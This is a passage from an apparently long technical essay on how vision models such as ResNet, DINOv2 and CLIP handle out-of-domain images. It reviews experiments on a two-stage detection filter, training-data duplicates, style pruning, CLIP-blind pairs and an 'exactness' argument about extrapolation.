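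Even with these reservations, the thesis is hard to reconcile with a complete loss of domain information. Nearly all ImageNet images are photographs, so by the theorem's logic, the difference between a photograph and a drawing does not help a network trained on them. Yet the network's features seem to contain that difference, or something closely correlated with it. Yang and colleagues could reply that ImageNet covers so many subjects that its class features also distinguish domains. That reply fits the results for hands and scenes better than those for artworks, which show many of the same subjects as photographs.

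Dragan's plots are partly consistent with the familiarity hypothesis. Out-of-domain images tended to produce a larger total activation than ImageNet images. In the ResNet, their strongest activations were weaker but their middling ones were stronger, which is compatible with the hypothesis because a larger total can come with a smaller norm. For example, four features with activations (10, 0, 0, 0) have a total of 10 and a norm of 10, while (3, 3, 3, 3) has a total of 12 but a norm of 6. In Inception, however, even the strongest activations were higher for depth images and artworks than for ImageNet images, which the hypothesis doesn't predict.

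In a last experiment, Dragan fine-tuned both networks on SUN and compared the new SUN features with the original ImageNet features. Accuracy rose from 90.7% to 95.8% for Inception and from 91.2% to 99.8% for ResNet, which he interprets as the features becoming more descriptive of SUN. But the two sets of features now came from networks with different weights, so the boundary could have separated the networks instead of the images. Running ImageNet photographs through the fine-tuned networks too would have settled this. Without that comparison, the experiment doesn't show whether fine-tuning preserves or destroys domain information.

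### The two-stage filter

Yang and colleagues' remedy is to use two sets of features. Pretrained DINOv2 features are excellent at rejecting out-of-domain images but poor at rejecting unseen classes, and fine-tuned features are better at the second task. Averaging the two scores would let each network's weakness spoil the other's strength, so the detector applies them in sequence:

1. Compute the image's features with the pretrained DINOv2 and find the distance to its 50th nearest training image. If the distance exceeds a limit that 99% of the training images satisfy, reject the image as out-of-domain.
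2. Otherwise, compute the features with the fine-tuned network and apply an ordinary score, such as the KNN distance, to decide whether the image belongs to an unseen class.

With KNN as the second stage, the fine-tuned ResNet-50's average FPR@95 fell from 25.8% to 2.5% on out-of-domain images but stayed at about 64% on unseen classes. The table gives both figures for six of the datasets, with unseen classes first.

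| Training set | Softmax | Mahalanobis | Filter, then KNN | Pretrained DINOv2 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue | 59.1 / 53.0 | 40.8 / 12.5 | 41.5 / 0.2 | 67.4 / 0.0 |
| Satellite images | 41.3 / 49.8 | 51.4 / 13.7 | 49.6 / 1.5 | 69.1 / 0.3 |
| Food | 74.9 / 63.7 | 76.8 / 52.1 | 73.5 / 2.3 | 80.0 / 0.6 |
| Garbage | 68.0 / 42.0 | 59.8 / 13.9 | 76.5 / 2.1 | 87.2 / 0.4 |
| Rocks | 85.8 / 71.8 | 83.1 / 44.2 | 75.1 / 52.5 | 91.9 / 6.6 |
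| Kidney tissue | 84.2 / 76.6 | 91.4 / 3.8 | 92.2 / 0.4 | 89.3 / 0.0 |

The filter's success shows that DINOv2's features contain the domain information. Yang and colleagues also present this success as strong evidence for their theory, but the filter would work just as well if the fine-tuned ResNet-50 had kept the domain information in a form that common scores use poorly.

The choice of second stage affects the results more than one would expect. When the second stage used the Mahalanobis distance, 11.8% of out-of-domain images still passed on average, although the first stage was the same. If the first stage rejects an image, the second stage should not change that result, so the difference may come from how the program combines the two scores into a single ranking.

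The filter works poorly on the rocks, where more than half of the out-of-domain images passed. That dataset mixes close-ups of minerals with landscapes and even includes a kitchen with a marble countertop. Such outliers raise the distance limit needed to accept 99% of the training images to about 1.78, compared with 0.47 for colon tissue. Lowering the requirement to 98% reduced the FPR@95 from 52.5% to 27.9%, but it also rejects more familiar images. The pretrained features alone reached 6.6% on the same dataset, so the fixed limit causes most of the errors. If the average included the rocks, the filter with KNN would accept about 7% of out-of-domain images instead of 2.5%, still far below the 19% for the Mahalanobis distance alone.

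## Whether broader training removes the limits

DINOv2 probably works well as a filter in large part because its training images were varied, and variety might also fix the other problems with unfamiliar images. One view is that networks fail on sketches and X-rays because their training data were too narrow, so broad enough data would fix the failures. The opposing view is that a network only fits what it has seen, so broader data would extend the range of images it can handle but would not remove the limit.

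Both views predict that adding drawings to a training set of photographs will improve results on drawings. Their predictions differ for kinds of images that the broader training set still lacks. Testing this requires knowing what the training set contains, which is difficult when it has hundreds of millions of images from the web.

### How CLIP and DINO learn

CLIP has two networks, one for images and one for text, and trains them on images paired with captions from the web. The image network can be a CNN or a transformer. For a batch of $N$ pairs with image features $f_i$ and caption features $t_i$, training minimizes

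$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \frac{e^{\cos(f_i,\,t_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\cos(f_i,\,t_j)/\tau}}$$

together with the same expression with images and captions swapped. The temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes high similarities from low ones. The loss is small when each image is more similar to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch, so researchers call it contrastive.

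CLIP can then classify images without training on labeled examples, which is called zero-shot classification. Someone writes a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and the program picks the class whose text features have the highest cosine similarity to the image's features.

The DINO networks, including DINOv2, learn from images alone. During training, each network receives different crops of the same image and learns to produce matching outputs for them.

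### CLIP's robustness gains

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs. They tested it on seven datasets that differ from ImageNet, including ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. On average, a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet made five times as many mistakes on these datasets as on ImageNet's validation set. Zero-shot CLIP reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on these datasets by up to 75%.

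Networks that do better on ImageNet usually do better on the other collections too, so a fair comparison has to allow for ImageNet accuracy. Effective robustness does this by subtracting the accuracy one would expect:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)\big)$$

Here $\beta$ is a curve fitted to networks trained on ImageNet. For example, a network with 68% accuracy on ImageNet should reach about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. If it reaches 45% instead, its effective robustness is 31 percentage points.

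All the zero-shot CLIP models, which included both ResNets and transformers trained on the same image-text pairs, had much higher effective robustness than ImageNet networks. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) report in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* that the models' architecture and size made no difference to robustness. CNNs can therefore share CLIP's gains, though they need about three times as much computation as the transformers to reach the same accuracy.

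Most of the advantage disappeared when Radford and colleagues trained a linear classifier on CLIP's features with ImageNet's labels. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R and 2.8 on ImageNet-Sketch. The features did not change, so the loss must come from the new classifier, which evidently gave weight to patterns that are useful mainly in ImageNet photographs.

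The best CLIP model also beat the best ImageNet network, an EfficientNet, in linear probes on 21 of 27 datasets. It was 14.7 points better on German traffic signs. Radford and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's single label for all traffic and street signs may have encouraged the EfficientNet to ignore differences between them. That would be the kind of compression found in the tunnel experiments. On PatchCamelyon, a dataset of tissue slides, the EfficientNet was slightly better, and both did poorly.

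The gains also depend on how the images differ from the training data. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) reports that CLIP generally did no better than standard networks except on natural shifts, which are differences between collections of real images rather than distortions added by a program.

### Data or captions?

CLIP differs from an ordinary classifier in several ways. Fang and colleagues tested five possible causes of its robustness: the number of training images, the kinds of images, the captions, the text prompts used for classification, and the contrastive loss.

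To isolate the effect of captions, researchers found the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training images. They trained one ResNet-50 on these images with CLIP's method and another with ordinary class labels. Both types of network showed the same relationship between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on other datasets, and neither came close to the robustness of the original CLIP. Starting from the original CLIP's text network raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

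This comparison was made at low accuracy. The best network trained on captions reached only 31.5% on ImageNet and 2.7% on ImageNet-Sketch, so any advantage from captions would be hard to detect.

In a second experiment, Fang and colleagues used about 15 million captioned Flickr images from the YFCC collection. They trained a transformer on the images alone, then fine-tuned it as a classifier on the 11% of images whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. The classifier reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted collections, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP trained on all the images and captions. Its effective robustness was also similar to CLIP's. Captions therefore weren't necessary for the gain, although they made it easy to label millions of varied images.

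The other causes did not explain the robustness either. More than a hundred combinations of prompts gave no real improvement, and neither did contrastive training on ImageNet. Earlier research had found that training on a random subset of the images changes accuracy but not effective robustness. The remaining explanation was the kinds of images in the training set. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) similarly reports that CLIP models trained on web data are robust, while those trained on ImageNet images with captions are not.

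This supports the view that narrow data cause the failures, but it doesn't show why varied web data help. Training on a wide range of photographs might produce features that also work on drawings. Or the web data might contain drawings, including some of the test images.

### Near-duplicates in CIFAR

Even small, carefully assembled datasets can have copies of their test images in the training set. *Do we train on test data?* (Barz and Denzler, 2019) looked for such copies in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Barz and Denzler trained a small CNN on each training set and used its features to find every test image's nearest neighbour among the training images. One person then inspected the pairs in order of increasing distance and stopped after 20 pairs in a row showed different things.

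The search found training-set duplicates for 286 of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10 and 891 of the 10,000 in CIFAR-100. Most were the same photograph with changes in colour, position or scale, and others were very similar photographs. The paper's headline figures of 3.3% and 10% also include duplicates within the test sets.

A ResNet-110 mislabeled none of the CIFAR-10 test images that had duplicates in the training set, compared with 5.3% of the full test set. On CIFAR-100, it mislabeled 2.9% of the duplicates and 26.1% of the full test set. When Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates with new images, the average error of six CNNs rose by 0.41 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 points on CIFAR-100. The ranking of the networks hardly changed.

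Memorization may not explain all of the increase. The published figures imply that the ResNet-110 mislabeled more than a third of the replacement CIFAR-100 images but only about 28% of the images that stayed in the test set, so the replacements were probably harder than average.

The number of duplicates found also depends on the search method. Barz and Denzler mention that Recht and colleagues had put the share of duplicates in CIFAR-10 at 8%, more than twice Barz and Denzler's own figure. A search can only find duplicates that its features place close together, and someone has to decide how similar two photographs must be to count as duplicates.

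### Removing the training images closest to the test

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, applied a similar search to LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images. They measured similarity as the cosine between features from one CLIP model, then trained other CLIP models on subsets of the collection. About 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch's images had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set.

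CLIP was more accurate on sketches that more closely resembled its training images. It correctly labeled 35% of the sketches whose closest training image had a similarity of about 0.38, and up to 69% of the sketches with a near-copy in the training set.

This correlation doesn't show how much CLIP depends on similar images, because common, clearly drawn subjects may be both easy to recognize and frequent on the web. The researchers therefore removed images and retrained. They first reduced LAION to about 200 million images by removing duplicates and added ImageNet's training images. For each test image $t$, they found its highest similarity to any ImageNet training image,

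$$s_{\max}(t) = \max_{x \in \text{ImageNet}} \cos\big(f(t), f(x)\big)$$

and removed every LAION image that was more similar to $t$ than that. If a sketched hound's closest ImageNet photograph had a similarity of 0.6, every web image above 0.6 had to go. The remaining collection was no closer to any test sketch than ImageNet was.

For ImageNet-Sketch, this meant removing 8.3 million images, about 4% of the total. Accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. A network trained on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on ImageNet, would be expected to reach only about 14% on the sketches. A matching procedure for ImageNet-R removed 5.7 million images and lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%.

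Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that close matches explain only a small part of CLIP's performance and that it learns more general features from large, varied data. But the procedure removed only the images closest to each test sketch. If no image in ImageNet resembles a sketch of a hound, the similarity cutoff is low and many web sketches are removed. If the cutoff is higher, sketches of other animals, or of hounds in another style, can stay in the training data. CLIP could learn from them what an ear or a paw looks like in pencil. The researchers raise this possibility and say that their experiment doesn't measure performance on a style absent from training.

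### Removing whole styles

Measuring that requires removing a style completely. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues came close in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024). They labeled 19,000 random LAION images as natural, rendition or ambiguous. Natural images were photographs and realistic pictures with fine texture, while renditions were sketches, paintings and graphics with flat or simplified texture. The team then trained classifiers to sort the rest of the collection instead of relying on similarity to particular test images.

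The earlier experiment had used a similarity search to remove images resembling those in six test sets, but the classifiers showed that most of the renditions were still there. They made up at least 6.4% of the remaining images, compared with at least 7.9% before the removal.

The researchers assembled 57 million images that the classifier judged natural with high confidence, and trained a CLIP transformer on them from scratch. For comparison, they trained the same network on equally large sets that included renditions. The table shows average accuracy on five test sets of photographs and seven of renditions, after removing test images that belonged to the wrong group.

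| Training set of 57 million images | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced with renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million replaced with renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Models trained without renditions were less than half as accurate on renditions as models trained on the random sample. They were slightly more accurate on photographs, so the selected images weren't worse training data in general. The relative drop in accuracy on renditions was about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that models trained on web-scale data only appear to generalize to unfamiliar styles.

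The two pruning experiments are compatible. Removing the sketches closest to the test images barely hurts performance if millions of other drawings remain, while removing nearly all drawings hurts it a lot. The network apparently needs examples of the style, but they don't have to closely match the test images. This fits Kempf and colleagues' finding that their CLIP models failed on doodles when trained without any.

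The experiment also shows some transfer from photographs. An accuracy of 17.8% is far above chance, and networks trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. Training on the random sample, which contained an estimated 8% to 14% renditions and many ambiguous images, gave an accuracy of 39.6%. So broad training on photographs makes a few examples of a new style more useful, but it doesn't replace them.

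Some of the 17.8% may come from drawings that were not removed. The classifier's precision was 98% on validation images, so around a million of the 57 million could have been mislabeled. Removing flat textures also removed the images most likely to train a network to recognize objects without fur or shading, which may be why the loss was so large.

The main experiments used only transformers and one broad distinction between kinds of image. Kempf and colleagues' ResNet-50s and the CNNs in the original CLIP family give some reason to expect similar results for convolutional networks. X-rays and micrographs would need separate tests.

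### CLIP-blind pairs

Features learned through broad training can also miss visible differences between images. In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong and colleagues (2024) searched for "CLIP-blind pairs", which are pairs of images with similar CLIP features but different DINOv2 features. They inspected each pair, described the visible difference, and wrote a question about it.

*See What You Are Told* (2025) reports that the resulting benchmark has 300 images. It tests language models that accept images as input, many of which use CLIP to process those images. A model scores a point only if it answers the question correctly for both images of a pair. All the models that Tong and colleagues tested, including GPT-4V, did poorly on simple questions about visual details.

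A related benchmark tests CLIP directly by having it match each image in a pair to the right caption. *un²CLIP* (2025) describes 15 pairs for each of nine kinds of difference, such as orientation, number, colour, viewpoint and whether a particular part is present. Guessing a caption independently for each image would get both right a quarter of the time. If CLIP gave both images the same features, it would choose the same caption for both and always get one wrong.

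Two examples in *CLIP-MoE* (2024) illustrate different failures. For two photographs of an alarm clock, CLIP matched both to "hour hand points at 10", as expected if its features barely register the hand's position. For two photographs of a rabbit facing different ways, it matched each image to the other's caption. The features of the two images must therefore have differed, but CLIP connected the difference to the wrong words. A linear probe on those features might still distinguish which way the rabbit faces.

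Several later methods improve on these benchmarks:

- *CLIP-MoE*, which combines several versions of CLIP's layers, made the correct match in most of the examples its paper shows.
- *un²CLIP* fine-tunes CLIP to capture more visual detail. It raised the average score of several CLIP models and slightly outperformed other recent methods.
- *Img-Diff* (2024) describes training on synthetic pairs of images in which one object has been replaced. One small model trained this way beat GPT-4V and Gemini by up to 12 points on the benchmark of questions.

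Any new model should do somewhat better on the pairs, because Tong and colleagues chose them to be difficult for the original CLIP, and a model with different weaknesses would make fewer errors on them. Researchers still use the pairs to study what vision-language models miss, as *VisualScratchpad* (2026) does by switching off individual concepts inside CLIP.

The pairs are a different problem from unfamiliar styles, because rabbits and alarm clocks are ordinary subjects in web data. A likely cause is the training objective. If captions rarely mention which way a rabbit faces, matching images with captions does little to make CLIP represent it, however many rabbits are in the training data. The success of fine-tuning suggests that changing the objective can help without a wider range of images.

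### The exactness argument

*Exactness at Inference*, published in September 2026, gives a theoretical case for the view that wider data only moves the boundary. Its central claim is that a model generalizes outside its training distribution only if it computes the same rule that produced the data. The argument has seven steps:

1. **A ReLU network computes a function made of flat pieces.** This is the same division into regions that Hein and colleagues used to explain high confidence far from the data. With one input, the function is a chain of straight lines.
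2. **Flat pieces only approximate a curve, even within the training data.** A straight line joining two points on the curve $x^2$ is off by up to $h^2/4$ if the points are $h$ apart. More pieces reduce this error but never remove it.
3. **Outside the training data, the outermost pieces continue unchanged.** A network that has learned $x^2$ between −3 and 3 may continue along the line $6x-9$. Its error is then $(x-3)^2$, which is 9 at $x=6$ and 49 at $x=10$.
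4. **The network extrapolates correctly if the true rule also consists of flat pieces and the data reveal all of them.** A ReLU network can learn the absolute value $|x|$ from a limited range and continue it correctly. It can also represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but not learn the whole sawtooth from data that cover only three.
5. **The same condition applies to models in general.** A model's computation is exact if its parts and operations correspond to those of the process that generated the data, for every possible input. Close agreement on the training data isn't enough.
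6. **An output inherits the limits of every fitted component used to compute it.** Adding an exact component elsewhere in the system doesn't help that output.
7. **More data therefore improves the approximation without making it exact.** Where existing networks are exact, people built the right structure into them in advance.

A small experiment illustrates the second and last steps. Networks with twelve hidden units learned $x^2$ from between 5 and 150 points. With more points, the number of bends rose only from 10 to 12, but the error fell from 0.399 to 0.052. Most of the improvement came from placing the bends better, and the result was still made of straight segments.

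Nearly everything in a CNN's features comes from fitted filters, so by this argument the features are approximations for any kind of image. Designers built in the sliding of the same filter across the image, but the paper cites evidence that CNNs can fail even after a modest shift or other spatial change to an image.

### Objections to the exactness argument

The first four steps are well supported for the networks they describe, but the third applies only partly to image classifiers. The paper limits its claim about growing errors to networks that predict unbounded numbers and have no normalization. It accepts Kang and colleagues' finding that other networks tend toward a constant answer, and counts this as the same failure because a constant isn't the true rule either. The argument is consistent, but it can't be used to predict how a classifier will behave on an unfamiliar image, only that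 its computation will not be exact.

A classifier also doesn't need exact scores to give correct labels. Suppose the true rule assigns an input to class one if $x^2 - 1$ is positive, and a network computes $|x| - 1$ instead. The error in the score grows without limit as $|x|$ increases, but the two expressions have the same sign for every $x$, so the label is correct at any distance from the training data. The same rule can be written as $|x| > 1$, which a ReLU network can represent exactly, so whether the network counts as exact depends on how one describes the rule.

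This matters more for photographs, because nobody can write down the rule that makes an image a picture of a dog. The paper's clearest cases are formulas and logical relations, whose rules are known, and it concedes that approximation may be enough for perceptual tasks. It cites experiments by Li and colleagues on visual puzzles, in which models that wrote programs did better at precise computation and models that predicted answers directly did better with "fuzzier perceptual concepts". Recognizing a sketched dog seems closer to the perceptual kind of task.

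The paper acknowledges that it extends its claim from ReLU networks to all models by argument rather than proof. Its strongest experiment compares networks with a program that searches for formulas, using data from $\sin(x^2+y^2)$. The program recovered the formula and made almost no error on distant points where the training data and the function's periodicity determined the answer. The networks had an average error of 4.43 on these points, although the true values lie between −1 and 1. A distance-based detector wrongly rejected the same points.

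So an input can be far from the data and still have an answer, which is a reason for caution when using detectors based on nearest neighbours. But the program could use a sine function because people had included one in its vocabulary. It returned a wrong formula when the researchers removed that function, and there is no comparable vocabulary for dogs, sketches and X-rays.

CLIP's 17.8% accuracy on renditions after training almost entirely on natural images shows that approximate features can partly transfer to a new style. This refutes the paper's claim only if "generalizes" includes partial success. Under the paper's stricter standard, a counterexample must match the true rule exactly on changes chosen to be difficult. Hardly any image classifier generalizes by that standard even within its training distribution, so the standard is little help in predicting which features will be useful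 on a new kind of image.

According to the paper, a scaling result could also refute its claim, if performance outside the training data kept improving with more data or larger networks at a rate that didn't shrink toward zero. Training on more photographs improved CLIP's accuracy on renditions, but far less efficiently than adding renditions did. The largest set of natural images had 57 million, too few to tell whether the improvement would continue or level off.
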